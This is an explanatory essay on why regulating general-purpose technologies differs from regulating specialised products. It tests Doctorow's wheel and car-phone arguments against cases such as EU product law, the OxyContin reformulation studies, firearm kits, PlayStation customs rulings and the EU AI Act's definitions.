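# Why regulating general-purpose technology differs from regulating specialised products: the dual-use and feature-removal arguments

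## How product rules work, and what "general-purpose" and "dual-use" mean

Product regulation is the law on which goods companies may sell and how safe those goods must be. Nearly all of it starts from what a product is for. Because officials know that a toaster is for toasting bread, they can decide how hot its casing may get, which parts the maker has to change and when the maker must recall a faulty batch. Some technologies have no single purpose. Electricity powers hospitals and casinos, and a computer runs whatever program its owner loads.

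People make two arguments about that difference. According to the dual-use argument, nobody can redesign a general tool such as a wheel so that it stops working only for criminals. According to the feature-removal argument, lawmakers can order a function removed from a specialised product, such as a phone from a car, and still have the product, but nobody knows how to build a computer that would comply with the same kind of order. The best-known version of both arguments comes from a 2011 talk by Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner. People now use them in disputes over 3D printers and AI models.

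### The ordinary tools

*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's general law on consumer products, illustrates the usual approach. Companies may sell only safe products, and a product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it carries no risk or only "the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". A kitchen knife passes, although it can cut off a fingertip, because it must be able to cut to be useful. A teddy bear that could cause the same injury would fail. The amount of danger the law tolerates therefore depends on the product's purpose, and without a purpose there is no standard for judging the danger. The regulation does not cover food, medicines or aircraft.

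American courts disagreed about whether a car's purpose extends to protecting people in a crash. In the Eighth Circuit case *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), a driver sued over a steering assembly that had not caused his crash but had, he claimed, injured him in it. General Motors replied that it had no duty to design for collisions, a position another appeals court had accepted two years earlier in *Evans*. A Nebraska court later set out both views in *Friedrich v. Anderson*. Under *Evans*, a maker owed the buyer a car reasonably fit for its intended use and free of hidden defects. Under *Larsen*, the maker did not have to build an accident-proof car, but did have to take reasonable care over foreseeable use, including the possibility of a crash. The judges in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* were already calling *Larsen* the landmark decision, and its view eventually prevailed,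 so a car's fitness for purpose now includes how it performs in a crash.

Product rules cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended purpose. Under the BSIF's *Good practice for digital instructions for use by manufacturer* (2024), guidance from a British trade body for safety equipment, makers have to put themselves in the position of the average user, and a firm that sells a tool to professionals has to allow for amateurs using it.

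Some companies sell raw stuffed chicken in a breading that has been heated, so it looks cooked. The labels told people to cook it properly, but people often didn't. Health officials investigated 14 salmonella outbreaks from such products between 1998 and 2021, five of which led to recalls, according to *Salmonella As an Adulterant in Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which oversees meat and poultry in the United States. In *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024), FSIS concluded that labels and public advice had failed, and it declared such chicken unfit for sale if it contains one or more colony-forming units of salmonella (a measure of live bacteria) per gram. The industry objected that courts accept that proper cooking destroys salmonella and that consumers cook raw chicken properly. FSIS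 responded with research on how people prepare products that look cooked when they make them at home.

Nobody in that story meant any harm. "Foreseeable misuse" in product law is mostly carelessness and confusion, and the resulting harm can be grouped with intrinsic hazard, which is harm that a product causes through a fault or in ordinary use. The word "misuse" on its own is better kept for deliberately using a working product for a bad purpose. The EU regulation requires makers of some products to guard them against "malicious third parties", who are outsiders tampering with somebody else's product. Its list of things to assess does not include owners who intend to do harm with their own products.

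Safety standards define "safe" in terms a factory can check. In the EU, the European Commission decides which safety requirements a standard must cover. A product that follows the published European standard is presumed safe with respect to the risks the standard covers, but the authorities can still act if evidence shows that it is dangerous. Standards also depend on someone being able to measure what they require. FSIS had planned to start testing for its chicken limit in 2025. It then announced in *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) that testing would not begin on 3 November, because the available methods gave false positives, especially at low levels of contamination.

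Sometimes lawmakers skip the measuring and ban an ingredient outright. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) withdrew its permission for Red No. 3, a dye that gives sweets and icing a cherry colour. A 1960 law forbids the agency to authorise a colouring that causes cancer in humans or animals, and two studies had found cancer in male rats given high doses. The FDA did not think the dye endangered people, because the rats got cancer through a hormonal process that does not occur in humans, but the law still required it to act. Food makers have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes, after which they can still sell red sweets made with a different colouring.

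Regulators can also ban parts of a car for reasons unrelated to accidents. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against certain car technology linked to China or Russia. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* warns that those countries' governments could force suppliers to hand over data or provide remote access to the car. According to the news site The Record, the banned items include the units that handle a car's mobile, satellite and Wi-Fi connections. The restrictions begin with model year 2027. A carmaker can still sell its cars if it buys the modems from a supplier without those links.

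The last step is a recall, which applies to products already in people's homes. CPSC's *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards* (2026), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, covers about 11,480 toaster ovens sold in the United States. A fibreglass sleeve could fail to cover the power cord properly, creating a risk of shock or fire. Customers had reported four tripped breakers or outlets and one oven that stopped working, but no fires or injuries. Panasonic offered full refunds. In this ordinary case, the fault was in one part of one model, and the company knew which model it was.

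### Doctorow's talk and his two tests

*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), a talk given at a hackers' conference in Berlin, the Chaos Communication Congress, examines what happens when lawmakers apply these habits to computers. In the days of floppy disks, software companies tried to stop copying with hidden sectors and plug-in keys, which programmers easily got round. A United Nations treaty of 1996, the WIPO Copyright Treaty, then led to laws against breaking digital locks and against telling others how to do it. When Doctorow spoke, the US Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill to block websites accused of piracy, which never passed. He saw the entertainment companies as merely the first industry with a grievance against computers, and not a very powerful one. He expected bigger industries to follow once cars, radios and machine tools had computers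 in them, and thought they would all want a computer that ran every program except the ones they disliked.

He did not blame bad laws on stupidity. He pointed out that members of parliament are not elected to represent fields such as biochemistry, yet parliaments often pass sensible rules on technical matters because politicians rely on rules of thumb. Two of these are to ask whether a regulation will work and whether, in working, it will also have "lots of effects on everything else".

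Even in an easy case like the ban on Red No. 3, whether the rule passes the first test, that it will work, depends on what it is supposed to achieve. The ban will get the dye out of food, but the FDA's own evidence makes it doubtful that this will prevent any cancers. The ban does better on the second test, because it will disturb very little besides some recipes. Doctorow offered no study of how legislators decide, and agencies often do something more exact than apply a rule of thumb. FSIS, for example, published an analysis of costs and benefits along with its chicken limit. Still, the two tests are a reasonable description of how lawmaking feels from outside. Doctorow claims that they serve well for cars and houses but mislead people about the PC and the internet.

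### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

Doctorow took the term "general-purpose" from computer science. Economists and lawyers each use it to mean something different, and an argument that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

The economists' meaning of "general-purpose" goes back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*, which describes technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Such a technology is used in many sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. For example, a factory owner with electric motors can put a separate motor on each machine and lay out the whole building differently. Better motors make it more worthwhile to invent new factory designs, which in turn make it more worthwhile to improve motors. In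 this sense, a technology becomes general-purpose over time through adoption, as the electric motor did after starting out as a curiosity.

Computer scientists call a machine general-purpose because of what it can compute, regardless of how widely it is used. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could imitate any other computing machine if given a description of it, which today would be a program. An ordinary PC is such a machine, apart from the limits of its memory and speed. Many of the cheap chips inside household appliances are too, although each may run one program for its whole life, so a highly specialised product can contain a general-purpose computer.

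The legal meaning is the newest, and it applies to AI models. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions reproduced online by the European Commission (*Article 3*), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products built by others. The definition excludes models still in research or development, before they reach the market, and does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) trace the legal concept to this act. They found that three-quarters of the binding instruments they surveyed do not define it.

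In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) distinguish such a model from AI built for one task by how developers make it. Developers of a hiring model, for example, would train it on past cases whose outcomes they know, and an auditor could then check it on further cases of the same kind. A general-purpose language model learns by filling in missing words in a large amount of text. An employer can use it to judge job applicants even though nobody trained it for that, and the auditor has no single task to check it against.

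Intended purpose fits these models badly. According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, the AI Act borrowed the idea from product-safety law, and it means the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Dessislava Savova, a lawyer interviewed for the article, thought a chatbot provider could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing for it. A regulator might reply that a provider who lists the use in its own terms has plainly accepted it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged.

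Something can be general-purpose in one of these three senses but not the others. Electricity is general-purpose in the economic sense, but it is not a computer. An AI model can meet the legal definition on the day of its release, before any business has adopted it. The model is a large set of numbers that a computer uses to produce text or images, not a general-purpose computer itself, so Turing's result about machines that can run any program does not automatically apply to it.

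### What "dual-use" adds

In export law, "dual-use" means usable for both civil and military purposes. The EU's 2021 export-control regulation covers software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods, including things that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A company needs a licence to send a listed item out of the EU. The list is long and specific, and it often sets a performance threshold above which a machine is covered.

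Elsewhere, people use the term more loosely, for anything that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Biologists call research dual-use when a finding could help somebody make a germ more dangerous. Doctorow's bank robbers also fit this wider meaning, since no army is involved. But the wider meaning covers almost everything, because even a toaster can be used to hit someone. It is useful only as a matter of degree, judged by how bad the harm could be and how much the item adds to what a wrongdoer could already do.

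General-purpose and dual-use are separate properties, as a few examples make clear.

- **Electricity** is general-purpose in the economists' sense. Export lists name certain high-current power supplies because of their use in nuclear work, but they do not name electric current, so in export law it is not dual-use.
- **A PC** is general-purpose in the computer scientist's sense. The same machine can do a firm's accounts or crack its passwords, which makes it dual-use in the wider sense, though export controls on computers mostly concern far more powerful machines.
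- **Dimethyl methylphosphonate** is a flame retardant and also a precursor of the nerve agent sarin. It is dual-use in both senses and general-purpose in none.
- **A toaster** is neither, for any practical purpose. The danger in a badly covered power cord is an intrinsic hazard.

Many things, such as the flame retardant, are dual-use without being general-purpose. But something general-purpose can avoid being dual-use only under the export-law definition, because in the wider sense anything with thousands of uses will have some bad ones. Generality also makes it harder for an official to tell the good uses from the bad. Someone ordering a drum of the flame retardant has only a few believable answers when asked what it is for, whereas someone buying a PC could truthfully give almost any answer and then use it for something else the next week.

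## The dual-use argument: no one can make a wheel that fails only bank robbers

Doctorow asked his audience to imagine him telling a parliament that every bank robber drives away on four wheels, and asking whether its members could do something about it. They would say no, he argued, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that stays useful for ordinary purposes but is useless to criminals. He thought they would give the same answer even in an epidemic of robberies, with society close to collapse.

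The example takes a minute to tell and contains several claims:

1. People get enormous benefits from wheels, spread over countless uses.
2. Nobody knows of a change that would spoil wheels for robbers and for no one else.
3. Any change that hampered robbers would therefore cost every other user something.
4. Lawmakers who want fewer robberies should therefore act somewhere other than the wheel.

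Nobody will dispute the benefits of wheels, but their total size matters less than the share a rule would destroy, which can be tiny. If every car wheel had to carry a serial number, ambulances and lorries would still run, and factories would only have to add one stamping step. When Doctorow said that legislators would be foolish to "risk" the benefits of wheels, he made it sound as if all of them were at stake.

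The argument depends mostly on the claim that no one can design a wheel that fails only bank robbers. This is true of wheels because they work the same way on a getaway car as on an ambulance, which leaves an engineer nothing to build a safeguard around. The difference lies in the driver's intentions and what the vehicle is carrying. Somebody could fit a receiver that locks the wheels when the police send a signal, but the police would still have to work out by other means which car the robbers were in.

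Designers can prevent some misuses of other tools. Makers of industrial alcohol can make it undrinkable, and makers of satellite-navigation receivers can have them shut down at the speeds and heights of a missile. These measures work because the misuse involves doing something physically unusual with the product. The dual-use argument therefore doesn't hold for every tool with many uses, and has to be checked for each one.

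If each known change that hampers robbers also hampers somebody else, then some innocent people lose something, but it does not follow that every user does, or that they all lose equally. A wheel that shook badly above 130 kilometres an hour, for example, would bother a fleeing robber much more than a parent on the school run. Spoiling only the bad uses is a very demanding standard, and a change can fall well short of it and still be worth making.

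The conclusion also depends on a premise the talk omits, that either changing wheels would do more harm than good or lawmakers have a better place to act. For robbery, they plainly have better places to act, since banks can keep less cash in the tills and police can chase the one car involved. Similarly, safety officials write rules for blenders and lathes but mostly leave the electric motors inside them alone. Where no better place exists, someone has to weigh the harm of changing the technology against the benefit.

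### Tyre standards and number plates

Governments do regulate wheels. American safety standards, for example, require new car tyres to pass endurance and high-speed tests. Doctorow's claim that he would be unlikely to succeed if he wanted a legislature to regulate a wheel is therefore wrong if taken literally.

But tyre standards deal with intrinsic hazard, and the bank robber example is about misuse. A tyre that bursts on the motorway endangers the people in the car, so its owner wants it to meet the standard. A rule against misuse is aimed at an owner who wants the product to do exactly what the rule forbids, and who can modify it at home and look for ways round the test. Removing a hazard also improves the product for honest users, whose only loss is a higher price, while preventing misuse usually gives them nothing they wanted.

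So the argument survives tyre standards, as long as its defenders confine it to deliberate misuse.

Number plates are harder to dismiss, because the law requires them on the vehicle itself and the police use them against criminals. A plate makes a driver easier to find after a robbery, though it doesn't prevent anyone from driving to a bank. Everyone else loses mostly privacy. Robbers can use stolen plates, but stealing them takes extra effort and adds to the risk of getting caught. The wheel example shows at most that lawmakers cannot make a tool fail only for criminals. It does not apply to changes that make a tool's users traceable while leaving the tool working.

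### OxyContin, a pill with a selective change

When people say that nobody knows of a change that would block only the harmful uses, they are describing what engineers can do on a given date. In 2010 an American drug company began selling a product with such a change.

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. Each tablet held a large dose that was meant to be released slowly over 12 hours. Crushing or dissolving the tablet released the whole dose at once, and many people did this to snort or inject the drug. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) puts the strongest tablets at up to 24 times the dose of a typical quick-release pill, and notes that continuous use carried a raised risk of harm even under proper medical supervision. That risk was intrinsic to the drug, and the later redesign of the tablet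 did nothing to reduce it. Crushing the tablet to get high was misuse, and it involved a physical step that a patient following the instructions never takes.

Purdue's new tablet was hard to break, crush or dissolve, and in August 2010 the company stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. Patients who swallowed the new tablets whole still got pain relief. People could still swallow too many, and some websites explained how to defeat the tablet by baking, freezing or soaking it, but the change mostly made things harder for people misusing the drug.

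Purdue had commercial reasons for acting when it did. According to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a study of the company's internal documents, Purdue revived an old idea once the FDA became more demanding about safety. People are more likely to know of a selective change if someone has had a reason to look for one.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, studied what happened next. The whole country switched tablets at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the three economists used differences between states. In a national survey from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen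 most in the states with the most misuse to begin with. Their basic equation was:

*D*(state, year) = *α*(state) + *γ*(year) + *δ*(year) × *M*(state) + error

Here *D* is heroin deaths per 100,000 people and *M* is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the change. *α* accounts for permanent differences between states, and *γ* accounts for changes that affected the whole country in a given year, such as cheaper heroin. *δ* is then the number of extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people in each year, relative to 2009, associated with one more percentage point of earlier misuse.

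Before the change, *δ* was close to zero, so heroin deaths had followed the same course in states with high and low misuse. It rose in 2011 and kept rising until the data ended in 2013. In a version of the model with controls for state drug policies, each extra point of earlier misuse went with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 by 2013 and with a 0.8-point fall in misuse. That is 3.1 more deaths per 100,000 for every point of misuse that the new tablet removed. A full point is nearly all the misuse in Rhode Island, which had the most. For a state with misuse one standard deviation above the average, the estimate was 0.57 extra deaths per 100,000, at a time when the national rate had been about 1.

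Reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014, so the redesign worked as intended. But Alpert and colleagues found no net fall in overdose deaths in the first three years. The heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, and they calculated that it would have risen by only 21% without the new tablet, making the tablet responsible for as much as 80% of the increase. That estimate is their least reliable, because it depends on a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

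The finding that heroin deaths rose faster in high-misuse states is better supported. It held when the researchers excluded Florida, where the authorities were closing clinics that sold opioids freely. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern. Another team of economists, Evans, Lieber and Power, reported a similar result in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They found that heroin deaths had replaced other opioid deaths one for one.

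### The dispute over where the users went

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) used better sales data, available because The Washington Post had won a court order releasing records of every pain pill sold in the United States from 2006 to 2014. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20% by strength. Most of the rest was generic oxycodone, which people could still crush.

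In metropolitan areas with high exposure to OxyContin misuse, sales of the brand fell by an extra 15.1 morphine-equivalent milligrams per person after the change, while generic sales rose by an extra 10.3. So about 68% of the lost sales had moved to generics, or 55% by another method. When Zhang and Guth included both drugs in their analysis of heroin deaths, exposure to OxyContin no longer predicted those deaths, but it did again once they removed the generics.

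This challenge is serious but has weaknesses. The national survey had no question about misusing generic oxycodone, so Zhang and Guth used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, reasoning that people call the generic pills "Percs". Places with a lot of one drug also tended to have a lot of the other, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the main analysis of heroin deaths, neither drug's effect was statistically significant at the usual level. Zhang and Guth accept that some OxyContin users may have moved to heroin, and reject only the idea that the new tablet was the sole cause of the heroin epidemic.

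Graham and colleagues traced a different route, through Opana ER, a rival high-dose tablet that people could also crush. By January 2012 the growth in its use equalled about 41% of the national fall in OxyContin use. The figure was close to 100% in Tennessee and about 3% in Maine. Opana's maker began shipping a crush-resistant version the following month, and this was followed by a further shift to heroin in states where people had used a lot of Opana.

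*The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (2019) reports the result most at odds with the heroin story. The study compared adults who had misused OxyContin before the change with those who had misused only other prescription painkillers, 81,400 people in all. After the change, the OxyContin group's odds of misusing painkillers fell by about 21% relative to the other group, and their odds of starting heroin fell by more than half. Their overall heroin use did not measurably change.

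But a household survey cannot count deaths, which can rise without more people using the drug if it becomes more dangerous. Treatment-centre records also suggest the opposite. DiNardi (2025), in *OxyContin's Reformulation and Substance Use Disorder Treatment*, found that heroin admissions rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had previously been higher.

The new tablet probably moved some people to heroin, though how many is uncertain. For the wheel argument, which drugs people switched to matters less than the total number of deaths, and on this the rival economists agree: neither Alpert and colleagues nor Zhang and Guth found a fall in opioid deaths. Purdue had found a change that mostly affected misuse, which nobody can do with a wheel, but much of the benefit still disappeared because people could turn to other drugs. The case therefore gives some support to Doctorow's conclusion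 that the tool is the wrong place to act, even though his reason for it does not apply here.

This support is limited, because a crush-resistant pill might do more good over decades by keeping new people from starting, a possibility Alpert raised again in an article from the American Economic Association. Alpert and colleagues also thought that restrictions that also covered substitutes might work better than changing one brand, and that treating addiction might work better still.

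### Weighing the harm against the cost

So far the argument has treated the harm from misuse as a fixed background. But a lawmaker might put up with a worse wheel if the alternative were bad enough. To see how bad, it helps to write the comparison down. Changing the tool is worthwhile only if

*b*(1 − *s*)*H* > *cB* + *K*

where, counting everything per year:

- *H* is the harm from misuse;
- *b* is the share of that misuse which the change blocks;
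- *s* is the share of the blocked misuse that moves to another tool and does the same harm there;
- *B* is the total benefit people get from the tool;
- *c* is the share of the benefit lost;
- *K* is the cost of enforcement.

The left side is the harm avoided and the right side is the cost of avoiding it. A change that fails this test is a bad idea, but passing is not enough to justify a change, because another measure may do more good for less money. The two cases below use invented figures for the same imaginary tool.

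| | Minor misuse | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from misuse, *H* | $200 million | $100 billion |
| Share blocked, *b* | 100% | 10% |
| Share that moves elsewhere, *s* | 0% | 50% |
| Total benefit, *B* | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Share of benefit lost, *c* | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Enforcement cost, *K* | $50 million | $500 million |
| **Harm avoided** | **$200 million** | **$5 billion** |
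| **Total cost** | **$550 million** | **$1 billion** |

In the minor case, the change stops every criminal and none of them finds a substitute, but it is still not worth making. Honest users lose a thousandth of the $500 billion the tool gives them, which is more than all the harm there was to prevent. In the catastrophic case, the safeguard misses nine-tenths of the misuse, half of what it stops moves elsewhere, and enforcement costs ten times as much as in the minor case. It still avoids five times more harm than it costs.

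This result depends on how the $100 billion was estimated. Suppose it is the expected annual harm from a disaster that would cost $100 trillion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the harm avoided drops to $500 million, and the change is no longer worth its $1 billion cost. If no such disaster has ever happened, nobody can measure its chance by counting past ones. People who agree about the engineering can therefore disagree completely about the rule, and neither side can easily prove the other wrong.

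Severe harm also cannot justify a change if substitution is complete, because when *s* is 1 the left side is zero however large *H* is. If 90% of the blocked misuse in the catastrophic case had moved elsewhere, the change would have avoided $1 billion of harm, just enough to match its cost.

The OxyContin case comes close to complete substitution, at least in the early years. Patients lost little (a low *c*), so the new tablet did not need to save many lives to be worthwhile, but total deaths did not measurably fall. Whether *s* measures people or harm matters here. If a minority of users switch to something much deadlier, *s* can exceed 1 when measured in deaths, and the change then does damage even if *c* is zero.

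Removing a feature can also prevent only a small share of the harm. Canadian officials considered requiring all such opioid tablets to resist tampering. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, a study of that debate, reports that most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve snorting, injecting or smoking pills meant for swallowing. Tablets that nobody could crush would have prevented few of those deaths.

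Doctorow implicitly settles nearly all of these terms in the wheel example. The benefit *B* is about as large as any object's could be. The harm *H* is modest, since bank robbery is a small part of what goes wrong in a country. Substitution is easy, because robbers could keep their old wheels. He leaves out enforcement, which would require inspecting a great many garages.

The assumption that matters most is that *b* equals *c*. Because a wheel rolls in the same way for everyone, a change that stopped a tenth of getaways would stop about a tenth of all other journeys as well. Putting *b* in place of *c* and dividing both sides by *b* turns the test into

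(1 − *s*)*H* > *B* + *K*/*b*

Robberies would now have to do more harm than all the world's wheels do good, which is why the remark about an epidemic of robberies sounds right. Even robbers who brought society to the edge of collapse would hardly meet that condition, since a society without wheels would collapse too. But the remark is right only because *b* and *c* are linked. If a designer can block much of the misuse with little loss to other users, as Purdue could by making its pills harder to crush, a bad enough epidemic can change the answer, unless people can simply switch to something else.

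Near the end of the talk, Doctorow allowed for misuse more alarming than bank robbery. He said that some programs will "even freak me out", and that he could see why people who want to limit computers will find an audience. But he argued that banning programs would be "wholly ineffective" at preventing harm. In the terms used here, he let *H* grow and put *b* at roughly zero. Whether *b* is roughly zero for computers depends on how computers work, and the wheel example isn't evidence either way.

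## The feature-removal argument: when does a thing with a part taken out become something else?

To make his case about computers, Doctorow imagined asking the same parliament to ban hands-free phones in cars, with absolute proof that they made cars dangerous. He thought the members might well agree. People could dispute his evidence or the merits of the law, but very few would object that a car without a hands-free phone is no longer a car.

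Doctorow thought lawmakers relied on a rule of thumb that a specialised product has many features and can lose one without becoming much less useful. The rule misleads them when they think of programs as features. A computer running a spreadsheet appears to have a spreadsheet feature, so asking for a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets sounds no more drastic than asking for a car without a phone. Similarly, asking for an internet that doesn't carry BitTorrent, a system for sharing files, sounds like taking one pizzeria off the telephone network.

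His argument has five steps:

1. A hands-free phone is a separate part of a car, so a carmaker can leave it out and the rest works as before.
2. The ability to run a spreadsheet is not a separate part of a computer. The same circuits run spreadsheets and everything else.
3. Nobody therefore knows how to build a computer that runs every program except a forbidden one.
4. The nearest thing anyone can build is a complete computer with extra software that stops its owner from running the forbidden program.
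5. That extra software does harm of its own, because it takes control of the machine away from its owner.

Anyone can delete a spreadsheet program more easily than a mechanic can remove a phone from a dashboard, but the computer can still run the program if the owner reinstalls it.

People who repeat the argument often run together three claims:

- With the use blocked, the thing belongs to a different kind, so it is no longer really a computer.
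- Nobody can cut out the harmful use cleanly, because other uses depend on the same parts.
- Somebody can block the use, but only with a lock that the owner may want to break and that someone else has to police.

Any of these can be true without the others. A mechanic can take the engine out of a car cleanly, but what remains is arguably not a car. Blunting a kitchen knife stops it from cutting food as well as people, whether or not it still counts as a knife. A hotel television that requires a code for some channels is still a television and still shows the other channels, but someone has to keep the code.

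Doctorow's joke about cars that "stop being cars" is about what kind of thing a car is, while his remarks about what engineers know how to build are about whether a feature can be removed cleanly. In a later talk, *Dead canary in the coalmine*, he called the computer's ability to run any program "an iron law of nature". This is also a technical claim about what a machine can do, and it would hold whatever people called the machine.

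### Does a computer without spreadsheets stop being a computer?

Philosophers who study artefacts (things people make for a purpose) have asked what makes something a car or a chair. *Produced to Use* points out that many artefacts, such as screwdrivers and computers, are named for what they do, and that some philosophers have concluded that function is an artefact's essence. On this view, a car with its phone removed is still a car, because it is still for driving.

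The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes several more careful theories. In Lynne Rudder Baker's, a piece of metal becomes a stop sign when someone who understands what stop signs do sets out to make one and more or less succeeds. A sheet of scrap that a cosmic ray happened to turn red with white lettering would not be a stop sign. Whether a computer with a feature removed is still a computer then depends on how one describes its intended function. A machine that refuses to run spreadsheets is still a computer if computers are machines for running programs, but not if they are machines for running any program their owners load. Baker's theory gives no reason to prefer either description.

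Amie Thomasson gives function a smaller role. On her account, what a thing is depends on its makers' shared idea of it, which can include its shape, as with a tripod, and how people are supposed to treat it. People wash a sponge and throw away a paper towel, though both wipe up spills. Similarly, people's idea of a PC might include the freedom to install any software, in which case a locked machine would be a computer but not a PC.

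Beth Preston distinguishes the function for which people keep reproducing an artefact from its other uses in particular settings. Plates are for holding food, but people also put them under plant pots and stack them to press water out of tofu. A plate too light to press tofu is still a plate. This distinction fits PCs badly, because manufacturers keep making them partly for uses that nobody has listed.

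Lawmakers do not need to resolve this disagreement, because none of the theories measures what people would lose. A car that could not exceed 30 kilometres an hour would still be a car, but most drivers would hate it. Turning an old typewriter into a lamp makes it a different kind of thing but harms nobody.

What kind of thing an object is does matter when a statute names that kind. American dealers in "firearms" need a licence and must run background checks, and some companies that sold kits of gun parts argued that a kit was not a firearm. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court held 7–2 that the law covers at least some kits. Someone who had never seen one of these kits before had made it into a working pistol in 21 minutes. The majority reasoned that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one if its purpose is obvious, as when a friend calls an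 unassembled IKEA table a table.

They also pointed to starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events. Makers deliberately remove a feature by blocking the barrel, but the statute still counts a starter gun as a weapon. Someone with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour.

The judges admitted that some kits would be too incomplete to count, just as a heap of sand stops being a heap at some point as people take grains away. *Reading Law with Linguistics* (2025) warns that although a word such as "weapon" can stress function, readers need the context to tell whether it does. Here, the context led the judges to consider how much work it takes to turn the object on sale into a working gun. The EU's rule on when a modified AI model counts as a new one also makes a legal duty depend on such a boundary.

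### A blunt-ended knife, a silent e-reader, a console and a phone

Distinguishing features from capabilities is more useful than distinguishing between kinds of thing. A feature depends on a part that someone can remove, while a capability is something the whole system can do and may have no part of its own. This is also why it is hard to remove an ability from an AI model.

Lawmakers can treat stabbing more or less as a removable feature of a knife, but not slashing. If a factory rounds off the tip, stabbing becomes much harder, and a cook can still chop and slice, though not pierce a joint of meat. The owner could grind a new point, but most won't, so officials don't have to inspect kitchens. Slashing uses the same edge as slicing bread, so a factory can't remove one without the other.

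Two e-readers might both be unable to read books aloud, one because it has no speaker and the other because it has a speaker but no program to drive it. They would behave the same when sold, but anyone who could load software onto the second could make it read aloud. The missing speaker would be enough to enforce a law against e-readers that read aloud on the first device, while the law would work on the second only as long as something stopped the owner from adding a program.

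Customs officials faced this difference when Sony imported the PlayStation 2 games console into Europe. Video games carried a duty of 1.7% and computers none, and Sony sought a refund of about 50 million euros. According to the High Court of Justice's *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd. v Customs and Excise* (2005), British officials first said that the console was not a computer because users could not program it freely. European officials then accepted that users could, but still classed it as a video game because playing games gave it its "essential character".

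For goods made up of several components, European courts apply a test like the car-phone example: would the product keep its characteristic properties if one component were removed? In 2003 an EU court annulled the officials' regulation on Sony's PlayStation 2 because the rule they had relied on applies to components, and game-playing was a function of the console with no component of its own. The same court thought that a machine intended mainly for games could count as a video game even if it did other things. The Court of Appeal eventually ruled that the console was not a PC, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *PlayStation 2 is not a PC says Court of Appeal*. By then neither category carried any duty. The dispute had affected only what Sony owed, and the console could run the same programs throughout.

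On a phone that runs only approved apps, a company can block a single program and leave everything else working. Doctorow (2012), in *The Coming Century of War Against Your Computer*, cited the iPhone as a device that ran only what Apple trusted, whereas Android phones let owners decide. An order to drop one app from such a restricted phone looks like the ban on car phones, but it is easy to obey only because the company already blocks every program it has not approved. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no automatic check can correctly sort all programs by what they do. A company that blocked only a list of forbidden programs would therefore keep missing rewritten versions, so it has to control every program on the phone to block one dependably.

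### Is an appliance a computer with spyware added?

Doctorow expected companies to deny that they were restricting computers and to say that they were selling appliances, such as a box that only plays music or only runs Xbox games. This sounds harmless because manufacturers also put electric motors into blenders and dishwashers, and nobody worries about whether a blender can wash dishes. But a blender's motor only turns a shaft, and the jug and blades determine what the turning does, so nobody has to block the blender from washing dishes.

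A music player built from a PC still contains the rest of the PC. According to Doctorow, the maker adds software that blocks unapproved programs, hides what is running and prevents the owner from stopping it. He calls the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". In one of his examples, Sony put hidden software on six million music CDs to detect attempts to read the sound files. Another is Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld console that disabled itself if it detected that the owner had altered its built-in software.

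Doctorow's description does not fit every appliance. The law professor Zittrain (2006) noted in *The Generative Internet* that a manufacturer that knows exactly what a device has to compute can build the instructions into the hardware. Pocket calculators and coffeemaker timers work this way, and they have no hidden PC for a lock to protect. But Doctorow was right about many products that people think of as appliances. TiVo, a popular television recorder, ran on Linux, a general-purpose operating system, and most owners did not know they had bought a kind of PC.

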